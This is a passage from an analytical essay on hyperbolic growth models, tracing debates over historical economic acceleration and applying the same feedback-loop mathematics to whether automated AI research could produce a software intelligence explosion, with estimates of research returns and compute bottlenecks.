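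Christiano suspects that China would have industrialised soon after Europe even without European influence. A delay of a few centuries matters little on a scale of ten thousand years. Garfinkel cites estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano agreed that China's rapid population growth in that period looked like a blip, but he still thought there was a good chance of renewed innovation within 500 years.

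He may be right, but a model that allows errors of 500 years is very hard to contradict with events between 1500 and 1900. Errors that large also make it a poor guide to when the next acceleration might come.

### Nielsen's unbroken hyperbola

Nielsen (2016), in *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained*, goes much further than Roodman or Christiano. He argues against the economist Oded Galor's theory that developed countries escaped long stagnation around 1750 and poorer ones around 1900. Nielsen fits one hyperbola with b = 1 to Maddison's figures for world output and concludes that there was never any stagnation or take-off, which would mean the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth.

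Nielsen is right that a hyperbola needs no separate event to explain its steep part, but a smooth curve that passes close to the data doesn't prove that one process produced them. In the seven-interval example, the best-fitting formula has no take-off even though the economy had one. Maddison's world figures begin with AD 1, 1000 and 1500, so they give very little information about how growth varied between those dates. Nielsen also calculated growth rates from interpolated gradients, which would smooth over a sudden change between two dates.

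With Nielsen's constants, the output curve becomes infinite in 1979, so it must have stopped fitting the data before then. His population curve, which becomes infinite in 2044, gives 115 million people in AD 1, about a third below Kremer's figure. Nielsen explains this gap by saying that population followed one hyperbola from 10,000 BC to about 500 BC, went through a transition, and began a slower hyperbola around AD 500.

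So even his population record has a break in it. Yakovenko drew the same kind of graph but put the break around 1700. Both favour hyperbolas, yet they disagree by more than a thousand years about where one ends and the next begins, so the data are probably too sparse to locate the breaks.

### When the process behind the curve changes

More observations would not be enough if the process that generated them has since changed. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes this argument with an idea from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship they called the Phillips curve. The pattern came from a period when the US central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the bank later accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation,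 and the curve shifted.

Lucas concluded that economists should model the decisions that produce a curve, because the curve may change when policy does. Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, a well-measured exponential that would become a hyperbola if its cause changed in the right way. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then start running on the computers they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and infinitely many doublings are complete after 36 months. If the researchers sped up continuously instead of once per doubling, the singularity would come after 26 months.

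Yudkowsky doesn't believe those numbers, and uses them only to argue that faster researchers should mean faster progress. The same reasoning is an argument against extrapolating a hyperbola, as the fall in birth rates showed for population. It also means we can't infer from steady growth since then what would happen if machines took over research.

Hanson prefers what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases rather than from a detailed theory of the present one. For example, people predict when they'll finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than from this year's plan. Hanson likewise treats the next economic transition as another member of the series that includes farming and industry. He warns that new theories about distant events are easy to invent and hard to check.

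Yudkowsky replies that this Christmas resembles last Christmas far more than a self-improving machine resembles the spread of farming. People also choose different sets of past cases. Ray Kurzweil uses Moore's law, Hanson uses changes in economic growth, and one sceptic used predictions of a new world, which have never come true. With so few transitions on record, the choice of comparison largely determines the forecast. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data, so the lack of data also limits his alternative.

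### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree less about the future than about the past. Garfinkel says that, if one knew nothing else, two past jumps in the growth rate would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more. Christiano concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from history, but he considers that enough to reject the assumption that the future will resemble recent decades. Supporters of the theory that people and ideas feed back on each other can be equally cautious. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

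The hyperbolic and single-jump explanations differ on whether growth was already accelerating among farmers before 1500. The most useful evidence would be population histories for many regions between about 5000 BC and AD 1500, estimated from dated remains without assuming a growth rate. Once regional ups and downs are averaged out, growth should be faster in later millennia if it was hyperbolic, but should show no upward trend after the adoption of farming if farming brought a single jump.

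Regions with little outside contact, such as the Americas before 1492, would be especially valuable because they come closest to being independent observations. Comparing the archaeological estimates for China with its written records could help check the method.

Archaeologists would also need to date the start of intensive farming from tools and plant remains. Garfinkel admits that some papers may instead apply the label "intensive farming" to whatever period shows a surge in population. If so, the apparent match between farming and growth is circular.

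The disagreement about industry depends on how often people in China and other advanced economies outside Europe introduced better techniques between about 1000 and 1800. A rising rate would support Christiano's view that industrialisation was coming within a few centuries anyway. If the rate stayed flat or fell while population grew, something other than the number of people must have started the acceleration in Britain.

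## The same feedback loop applied to AI research

The industrial acceleration, whatever its cause, had ended by about 1970. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Scott Alexander (2019) gives a reason for its end that also suggests how it could resume. The essay, which he labels very speculative, grew out of a conversation with Paul Christiano.

Alexander plotted the doubling time of the world economy against the number of years left until 2020. For thousands of years the points ran roughly along a straight line towards a doubling time of zero, which they would have reached early in this century. Around 1960 the doubling times stopped getting shorter.

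His explanation starts from the loop in Kremer's model, in which extra output fed more people, which produced more inventors. Industrial societies had fewer children and put their extra output into machines. A tractor replaces many farm workers but can't invent anything, so output grew faster than the number of inventors.

AI systems that can do research would restore the feedback loop. Money would buy computers, the computers would run AI researchers, and their discoveries would make more money. Alexander argues that the AI wouldn't have to be much smarter than people, as long as a richer economy could buy more computing power for research.

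Alexander's graph is weak evidence of the slowdown, though the slowdown itself isn't really in doubt. One reader redrew the graph counting back from 2050 or 2100 instead of 2020, and the latest points moved so close together that a straight line passed through most of them. Alexander answered with a graph of Christiano's that plots doubling time against the size of the economy. It needs no end date and still shows the slowdown.

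A more serious problem with the explanation is that after 1960, rich countries did keep using their money to educate more people, who became researchers. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose steeply, but each unit of effort achieved less, so growth didn't accelerate. To bring back hyperbolic growth, AI would have to add research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

### The equation for AI software

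Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a model to make this comparison in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI progress so fast that years of advances happen within months or less.

Their model covers a narrower loop than Alexander's. They leave out the economy and ask only whether better AI software can speed up the search for still better software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes this simplification explicit in a similar model, which holds computing power fixed. No one has to build a factory or earn money before the next round of improvement, so this loop could turn much faster than the old loop between food and people.

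Let A be the quality of the software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Then, leaving out a constant,

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, E^λ/A^β. Doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If the software doubles in quality while effort stays the same, the growth rate is divided by 2^β, because the easier improvements are gone. This is Jones's equation from the discussion of Kremer's model, with λ in place of ψ and β in place of 1 − φ.

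While humans do the research, E depends on how many people the companies hire. Once AI systems do all of it, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E = k·A for some constant k. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. This is the hyperbolic equation with growth exponent b = λ − β. It has a singularity if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Each doubling of the software then adds more to the research effort than it adds to the difficulty of the next doubling. At r = 1 the two cancel and growth is exponential. Below 1, growth slows down even though machines do all the research.

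The feedback was stronger for the farmers in Kremer's model, where doubling technology could support eight times as many people. In the software loop, doubling A only doubles the workforce, so a much smaller increase in research difficulty is enough to stop growth from accelerating.

Here A measures efficiency, or how much research a given amount of computing power can do. Ord points out that the model therefore describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but none of them gets cleverer. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

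### The date in the model

Chan and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth exponent is therefore 0.39, and r is 1.40/1.01, or 1.386.

The date also depends on how fast software is improving when AI systems take over all research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of this model, uses an initial growth rate of 15.4% a month, equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. The time to the singularity is 1/(b × growth rate), which gives 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months. If AI systems took over all research on 1 January 2027, the quality of AI software would become infinite around 20 May 2028.

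Nobody involved expects the infinity to occur. According to Li and colleagues, the 2026 paper treats it as the point where the paper's model breaks down. Li and colleagues also say that their own dates only illustrate the mathematics.

Small changes in r have a large effect on the date. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the initial growth rate at 15.4% a month. Its lowest and highest values of r are the ends of one estimate's 90% credible interval, which Chan and colleagues cite. The values 1.2 and 1.9 are roughly the lowest and highest central estimates from three fields of AI research, according to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

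| r | Growth exponent b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Progress is ten times as fast after | Singularity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | −0.28 | 121% | never | never |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | never | never |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 87% | 29 months | 32 months |
| 1.386 | 0.39 | 76% | 15 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 53% | 6 months | 7 months |
| 2.09 | 1.10 | 46% | 5 months | 6 months |

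Li and colleagues turned the credible interval into a probability distribution for r, which gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median time to the singularity is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The average waiting time is infinite, because r could be so close to 1 that the acceleration is barely noticeable. All of these figures depend on the interval being right, which can't be checked with this calculation.

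They also studied what happens if improvements arrive one at a time and at random, as discoveries do. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the date of the singularity varies. If each discovery makes the software 1% better, the singularity comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each discovery doubles the software's quality, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

The central value of λ, 1.40, is surprising. Ord notes that Jones's equation keeps λ at or below 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. At 1.40, twice as many researchers achieve 2.6 times as much. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity.

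Kremer also estimated a value above 1, and specialisation could justify it. But millions of copies of one AI system seem more likely than human researchers to have the same ideas, and the equation puts no limit on how many can usefully work in parallel. Past data constrain the ratio r better than they constrain λ or β separately, but even the ratio can be misleading, as the next section explains.

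### The last two months

A forecast of a finite speedup is easier to take seriously than one of infinite growth. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would become ten times as fast after about a year and a half if nothing slowed the feedback loop. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

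The equation gives almost the same answer. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so progress is ten times as fast when nine-tenths of the time has passed. With Li and colleagues' starting rate, this happens in month 15. If the first doubling instead takes exactly 4.5 months, the singularity moves to month 19 and the tenfold speed-up to month 17. In both cases, software is about 370 times as good as at the start by the tenfold speed-up, after eight and a half doublings.

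The singularity follows less than two months later. Exame also reports that training a large AI model takes at least three months. Under the equation, software quality would therefore double infinitely many times before a company could train one model at today's speed.

This is possible in the equation because it treats every improvement as immediately available to the researchers making the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that how long each pass around the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time, determines whether a singularity is possible. He reaches that conclusion by first examining which growth equations have a singularity.

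### When accelerating growth reaches infinity

Suppose the gain per year is some function of the current level, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain of dA then takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times for every step from the starting level A0 to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

A becomes infinite at that date if the integral is finite, and otherwise never does. Ord also requires f to stay above zero at every level, so that growth never stops.

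For f(A) = A^1.39, starting from A = 1, the integral is 1/0.39, or about 2.6. It is finite for any power above 1, so every accelerating curve in the standard AI models has a singularity.

Ord shows that this comes from choosing a power of A. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A·log A

As in Lee's model of population, growth keeps accelerating but has no singularity, because the integral of 1/(A·log A) is log(log A), which rises without limit, although extremely slowly. The solution is a double exponential, which eventually grows faster than any exponential. A squares itself at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

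Such an equation could describe real research. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Their total output is then proportional to A·log A. Ord admits that this is a narrow case and that growth could easily follow a different pattern if researchers duplicate work or ideas get harder.

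A may also stay small until just before the singularity. If dA/dt = e^A, with time in years, A becomes infinite at a finite date, but a billionth of a year before that date it is only about 21. A forecaster who knew only that the equation had a singularity could not tell whether AI would become useful, let alone dangerous, before the equation stopped being accurate.

The papers define r differently. Ord uses it for the whole power of A, which is 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β. The central estimates give 1.39 and 1.386, which are this close only because β is almost exactly 1. If λ were 2.8 and β were 2, Ord's r would be 1.8 and Chan and colleagues' would be 1.4. Both definitions put the threshold for a singularity at 1. The growth exponent b is Ord's r minus 1.

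### How a delay removes the singularity

Ord explains why generation time matters using the slope of a graph, the rise divided by the run. A curve can reach infinity at a finite date only if its slope becomes infinite. If every generation of AI takes three months, the run stays fixed, and only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each brings a finite improvement, so A stays finite no matter how fast the improvements grow.

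If the generations get shorter, A can become infinite with much smaller improvements. Suppose the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into six months, so A becomes infinite in that time even if each generation adds the same fixed amount.

The generation time also has to shrink quickly. If successive generations took 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4, ... months, the total time would still grow without limit, like the doubling times in Lee's model.

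Li and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the AI research equation. They assume an improvement helps with research only after a fixed delay D, because companies have to train and deploy a new system first. Research effort today then depends on how good the software was D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good it is now.

Over the next D months, the research effort depends only on software that already exists. That effort is finite, so A is finite at the end of the period. The same argument applies to every later period of D months. So with any fixed delay, however short, A never becomes infinite, whatever the value of r.

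If r is above 1, growth still accelerates enormously. In the long run, the number of doublings so far grows by a factor of r in every period of length D. With r = 1.386 and a three-month delay, that number doubles about every 6.4 months. This is double-exponential growth, like that of Ord's A·log A. Without a delay, the equation needs a very particular formula to produce such growth, but with a fixed delay it is the normal result for any r above 1.

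The table shows how much difference three months makes with Li and colleagues' constants. Each figure is software quality relative to the start, and the last column assumes constant growth of 15.4% a month.

| Month | No delay | Three-month delay | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 26 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 18 | infinite since month 16.65 | 13.5 | 16 |
| 24 | | 52 | 40 |
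| 36 | | about 4,800 | 256 |

With the delay, software improves more slowly than under plain exponential growth for the first 21 months, then pulls far ahead. Someone who measured progress after a year would see no sign of the explosion already under way.

A three-month delay matters from the beginning because the first doubling would take only 3.9 months without it. A one-day delay would hardly matter until the doubling time had fallen to about a day, and by then the software would be roughly 200,000 times as good as at the start. The theorem rules out infinity in both cases, but only the longer delay would give people much more time to react.

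Some improvements could shorten the loop because they don't need a new model. Ord mentions an AI system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which can speed up AI systems already in use. Li and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a loop in which some improvements take effect instantly and others after a delay. No improvement is truly instantaneous, but the delays that matter may be much shorter than a training run. AI researchers could also look for ways to shorten training. Ord expects superexponential progress to end once the generation time can't get any shorter, and he concludes that a singularity is somewhat less likely than the standard equations suggest.

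### Limited computing power

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Some promising methods may show their value only in experiments nearly as large as a leading model's training run, and a million AI researchers could run very few of those on a fixed stock of hardware.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out this objection using a formula from economics for combining two inputs, here research labour and computing power. The parameter ρ describes how well one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, adding more of one input while the other stays fixed makes the rate of progress approach a ceiling. With ρ = −0.2, unlimited labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast as now.

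If the two inputs start with equal weight, the formula limits the speedup to a factor of 2^5, or 32. Ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 24 times as fast.

A ceiling on the pace of progress rules out a singularity, because hyperbolic growth requires a growth rate that rises without limit. But at 30 times today's pace, a year's progress would take 12 days. That would still be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, at least until new ideas became hard enough to find that progress slowed. The ceiling is also very uncertain. With ρ = −0.5 and equal weights, it would be only 4 times today's pace, and nobody has automated enough research to see which value is right.

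Companies could also use some of their AI workforce for other work, such as safety research. Li and colleagues find that setting aside a constant share delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. Setting aside half makes it take 2.6 times as long to arrive. For growth to be exponential instead of hyperbolic, the share has to rise as the software improves, reaching 47% when the software is ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as good. Few companies would do that voluntarily while competitors used their whole AI workforce to improve software.

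### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea of such growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues, among other things, that ideas get harder to find, and cites the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed to keep the density of computer chips doubling. Since it takes so much more effort just to maintain exponential growth, he sees little reason to expect anything faster.

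The AI research equation already includes this effect through β, so the answer depends on how large β is. The chip example is a poor one for Thorstad's argument. Over roughly four decades, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of density. If denser chips could do the research, and twice the density meant twice the effort, r would be about 5 and progress would explode.

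The estimate for the whole American economy in the discussion of Kremer's model also supports him. It was φ = −2.1, which means β = 3.1. With λ = 1, r is about 0.3, and progress would slow after research was fully automated with a fixed number of machines. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but at very different rates, so we need measurements of AI research itself to settle the question.

Thorstad also objects that supporters use local evidence for a global claim. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argued that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people can design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, and an average person would not have. Even if that comparison is sound, it covers only the range of human ability, so it can't show that the same relationship holds for machines far beyond that range.

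This is a good objection to the singularity, which requires r to stay above 1 forever. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits would eventually make the growth exponent negative, but their tenfold speed-up needs the equation to hold for only eight and a half doublings.

Part of the objection still applies, because past estimates of r come from periods when humans did most of the research. Using them for AI assumes that similar machines doing the work of millions of researchers would have the same returns as a few thousand people with different training and ideas. More data on human researchers can't test this assumption.

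### Whether the loop is already running

Companies have automated some AI research. According to GovAI's 2026 summary of a paper by Chan and colleagues, AI systems did 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. A few thousand people work on the most advanced AI systems. Once AI can do the same work, companies could run the equivalent of millions more.

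OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of AI agent activity for each human working day in mid-August. Li and colleagues caution that this kind of figure doesn't measure research effort as the equation defines it. An agent can be active all day without contributing much, and OpenAI reports that people still have to steer the work.

A loop can speed up research without sustaining its own growth. Suppose the number of humans stays fixed, and their work combines with AI work so that effort is proportional to A^s, where s is the weight of the AI contribution. The growth exponent becomes sλ − β, which is above zero only if s is greater than 1/r, or 0.72 with the central estimates. Below that, better software makes researchers more productive, but progress still slows unless companies keep adding people or computers. Anthropic's 26% is a share of tasks, so it doesn't give a value for s.

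Tom Cunningham and co-authors judged in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. Chan and colleagues also say that the explosion hasn't begun, according to Exame, but think the newest systems are probably getting close to the tipping point. AI progress has been fast throughout this period, but spending on computers and staff has also risen steeply. To tell whether the loop is contributing, researchers would have to separate its effect from that of the extra spending.

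## How dividing by one measured variable produces a singularity

Separating the effect of AI researchers from the effect of extra spending requires choosing what to divide progress by. Dividing efficiency gains by growth in the number of researchers alone can give a value of r above 1, and therefore a singularity, while dividing the same gains by growth in researchers and computing power together can give a value below 1. The mistake of dividing by a single variable is easier to see in simpler calculations, such as a graph of 1/Y.

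### The reciprocal of an exponential

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical analysis of historical income per capita distributions*, recommends plotting 1/Y, which turns a hyperbola with b = 1 into a falling straight line. But every falling straight line reaches zero, so fitting one to 1/Y will give a date for infinite Y whether or not the data contain any sign of a singularity.

Suppose Y really grows exponentially at rate g. Then 1/Y shrinks by the same percentage every year and never reaches zero. At time s its height is 1/Y(s), and it is falling at g/Y(s) per year. A straight line that continues downwards at that speed needs 1/g years to reach zero, because the two Y(s) terms cancel. It therefore puts the singularity at

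s + 1/g

A quantity that doubles every 131 days, close to the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use for AI software, has a growth rate g of 0.693/131 per day, so 1/g is about 189 days. An analyst who draws the line on day 0 forecasts infinity on day 189. By then the quantity is only 2.7 times as large, and the same method forecasts infinity on day 378, because the forecast date is always 189 days away.

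Fitting a line by least squares gives an even earlier date, because the fit includes older data, from when 1/Y was falling faster. With six months of daily measurements, the fitted line reaches zero about 100 days after the last measurement, and with a year of them, about 18 days after. With two years, it reaches zero more than four months before the last measurement, which should make the analyst doubt the fit.

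How fast the predicted date moves can help tell the curves apart. On a hyperbola with growth exponent b and a true singularity at T, the time left at date s is T − s = 1/(bg), where g is the growth rate at s. The straight line therefore predicts the date s + b(T − s), which moves later by 1 − b days per day. It does not move if b = 1, moves by 0.61 days per day if b = 0.39, and moves by a full day per day if growth is exponential. A forecaster who keeps old forecasts can therefore estimate b from how fast the predicted date has moved.

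For example, world population's growth rate of 2.1% a year in the late 1960s gives a singularity in about 2016. The rate of 1.2% at the start of the 2000s gives 2084, and the present rate of 0.83% gives 2147. The predicted date has moved later by more than a year for each year that passed, because growth has slowed.

A graph of 1/Y also compresses recent history. With population in billions, 1/N was about 5.9 in AD 1 according to Kremer's figures, 0.33 in 1960 and 0.125 in 2022. The years since 1960 take up less than 4% of the graph's height, although population more than doubled. A 10% error in the AD 1 figure moves that point more than twice as far as all the growth since 1960 moves the curve. Rough estimates of ancient populations therefore largely determine a line fitted with equal weights, and the line can fit the last sixty years badly without the error being visible on the graph.

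### Counting back from a chosen date

The choice of end date had a similar effect on Alexander's graph of economic doubling times. When a reader replaced 2020 with 2050 and 2100, a straight line could pass through recent points that had previously fallen off the line.

On a hyperbola, the doubling time is proportional to the time left before the singularity. If the growing quantity is plotted against the time left on logarithmic axes, and the chosen singularity date is correct, the points fall on a straight line. If that date is 2020, the time left shrank from 60 years in 1960 to 10 years in 2010, so the doubling time must fall to a sixth of its 1960 value over that period. If the date is 2100, the time left shrank only from 140 years to 90, so the doubling time needs to fall by 36%.

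The actual doubling time stayed at roughly 20 years, which differs from the first prediction by a factor of 6 and from the second by a factor of 1.6. On a graph whose doubling times run from decades to thousands of years, a factor of 1.6 looks like ordinary scatter. Changing the date barely moves the ancient points, since 1000 BC is about 3,000 years before either date.

A later singularity date implies less acceleration, so it is harder to contradict. Johansen and Sornette's fits to population had the same weakness, because dates from 2030 to 2050 all gave plausible exponents. Christiano's graph does not require choosing a date, but an analyst who chooses one by eye should at least show how the fit changes with other dates.

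The reader also asked why the graph left out points near AD 1 and in the 1100s and 1200s, and why it showed no periods of falling output. A shrinking economy has a negative doubling time, which a logarithmic axis can't show. Leaving out such periods makes history look smoother than it was.

### Growth rates that share an error with size

In a plot of growth rate against size, an error in the size affects both axes, because the growth rate is the gain divided by the size.

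Suppose a quantity is constant at 100, but measurements of it alternate between 98 and 102. Measured growth is 4.1% in intervals that start at 98 and −3.9% in those that start at 102. Growth seems to fall with size if we plot it against the starting size, and to rise with size, as it would on a hyperbola, if we plot it against the final size. Both patterns disappear if we use the average of the two sizes, which is always 100.

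Kremer used population at the start of each interval, so this error biases his results away from the hyperbola he found. It probably had little effect on his long series, because even large errors are small compared with the range of population sizes. Yearly data are more vulnerable, since an economy may grow by 3% in a year while later revisions change its estimated size by 1% or 2%.

De Long calculated early incomes from population growth, so growth and size are linked by construction in his output series. When population growth is near zero, an error of 0.1 percentage points a year in it changes his estimate of output by about a third. A regression of growth on output then has the same error on both sides, and more data points calculated in this way won't remove it.

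### One hyperbola divided by another

Nielsen divides his hyperbola for output by his hyperbola for population to get a curve for income per person. He finds that the resulting curve looks flat for centuries and then seems to take off, even though neither hyperbola contains a break.

The table shows why. It assumes that output becomes infinite in 1980 and population in 2050, which are round dates close to those in his fits for the world. Income per person is set to 1 in AD 1.

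| Year | Output growth per year | Population growth per year | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.051% | 0.049% | 1.00 |
| 1000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1.03 |
| 1500 | 0.21% | 0.18% | 1.11 |
| 1800 | 0.56% | 0.40% | 1.34 |
| 1900 | 1.25% | 0.67% | 1.81 |
| 1950 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.22 |
| 1970 | 10% | 1.25% | 7.73 |

Income per person grows at the growth rate of output minus that of population. For most of the period the two rates are nearly equal, so income rises by only 11% in 1,500 years. As output approaches its singularity, the gap between them widens, and income more than quadruples between 1900 and 1970.

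Nielsen uses this result as a further argument that history had no take-off. But he assumes that both series are hyperbolas, and the shape of the ratio depends on the gap between their fitted dates. If the dates were the same, income per person would never change, and if population's date came first, it would fall towards zero. In his own graphs, income per person drops below the fitted curve from about 1900 in Western Europe and about 1850 in Eastern Europe.

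### How one omitted input changes r

Estimates of the returns to research, r, also come from a ratio. In the equation for AI software, quality A improves at the rate E^λ/A^β, where E is research effort. If that rate is steady, E^λ and A^β must be growing equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of E)

So r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

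In an example with invented figures, efficiency triples each year, which is 1.58 doublings, and the number of researchers grows by a factor of 1.7, which is 0.77 doublings. Dividing 1.58 by 0.77 gives an r of about 2.1. With β = 1, if AI systems then took over all the research, efficiency in the equation would reach infinity in about 10 months.

But researchers also use computing power, or compute, to run experiments. Suppose compute doubles twice a year and carries half the weight in research effort. Effort then doubles 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.38 times a year. Software still improves at the same rate, but r falls to about 1.1 because the calculation now includes more of the inputs to research.

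Holding compute fixed weakens the loop further. AI systems can still supply more labour, but doubling the labour adds only half a doubling of effort. This halves the strength of the loop from 1.1 to about 0.6, which is below the threshold of 1, so there is no singularity. With these growth rates, the singularity disappears whenever compute has a weight above 29%. If compute grew as fast as the AI workforce, the loop would keep its strength of 1.1 and reach infinity in about six years.

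### What the published estimates measure

The most detailed data come from computer chess. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes estimates for Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its playing strength. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

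The result was r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just over one standard error below the threshold of 1, so it doesn't exclude values above 1. The measure of effort, the number of tests, is also unusual because each test consists of games that computers play. It therefore measures experiments at least as much as programmers' work. If AI systems replaced the programmers while the number of tests stayed the same, r for the relevant loop could be lower than 0.83.

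Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), programs that solve logic problems, and programs that solve linear optimisation problems. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but none was significantly above 1. For each field, the researchers had only an average rate of software progress to compare with the number of people publishing relevant papers. They describe this as updating on "a single data point", and they put more weight on chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly calls the evidence for hyperbolic growth in software "not conclusive".

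In 2025 Ho and Whitfill published newer estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% credible interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, which is above the threshold of 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include 1. One runs from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71.

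These three fields are not fully independent. Ho and Whitfill point out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique that draws heavily on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the people who developed that technique. But counting all vision papers would include much irrelevant work, so there is no clear way to decide which papers to count.

They also tried to measure research effort directly, using OpenAI's staff and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. The table compares their inputs with those in the invented example. Its last three rows are calculated from these inputs.

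| | Invented example | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Yearly growth in researchers or staff | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Yearly growth in compute | 4-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Weight of compute | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| r, counting people only | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| r, counting people and compute | 1.1 | 0.96 |
| Strength of loop with compute fixed | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The weight of 0.67 comes from a guess that compute accounts for between 59% and 75% of research spending. Spending share can serve as the weight because a company in a competitive market should spend on each input in proportion to how much it contributes. The exact share matters little, because compute's weight would have to be below 0.16 for the loop to reach 1.

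Ho and Whitfill reduce their other estimates in the same way. If labour has one-third of the weight and compute stays constant, r falls to a third of its value. The central estimates then lie between 0.4 and 0.63, and only one of the three intervals, the one for language models, still extends above the threshold, to 1.07. This assumes that the number of papers tracks all research effort, including compute. If it tracks only people, the original values of r are also too high.

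This affects the 17-month singularity from the previous section. Chan and colleagues define r for a world in which compute stays roughly constant, which they note should make r lower than the returns to all inputs together. But their calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's values before the reduction, and they acknowledge that the calculation ignores limits on compute. Dividing the λ of 1.40 by three gives 0.47, well below the β of 1.01, so growth would slow down after full automation.

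### Reasons the estimates could be wrong

Counting only OpenAI's inputs probably makes the estimate of r too low, because the company also uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise r, but the correction would have to be very large to sustain the loop. With one-third of the weight on labour, r would need to be 3, so total effort could have grown by at most 44% a year while efficiency tripled each year. OpenAI's own effort, weighted in the same way, grew more than threefold a year.

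Using the ratio to estimate r also assumes steady progress. If software progress was speeding up during those years, the true r was higher than the ratio, because effort was growing faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Ho and Whitfill think the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have been such an acceleration. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better ways to use tools.

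Growing compute can also bias the numerator. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which brings large gains with a lot of training compute and fairly small gains with little. Researchers who record the improvement as software progress may be counting gains that more hardware made possible. With fixed compute, similar discoveries might have helped much less, and r would be lower than history suggests.

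It isn't even clear which kind of efficiency to measure. The loop depends on how many AI researchers a company can run on its computers, but existing estimates for AI are based on how much computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. A model that takes less computing power to train doesn't necessarily take less to run. A company could use the computing power it saves to train a more capable model, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers that model would replace.

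### Whether labour can replace compute

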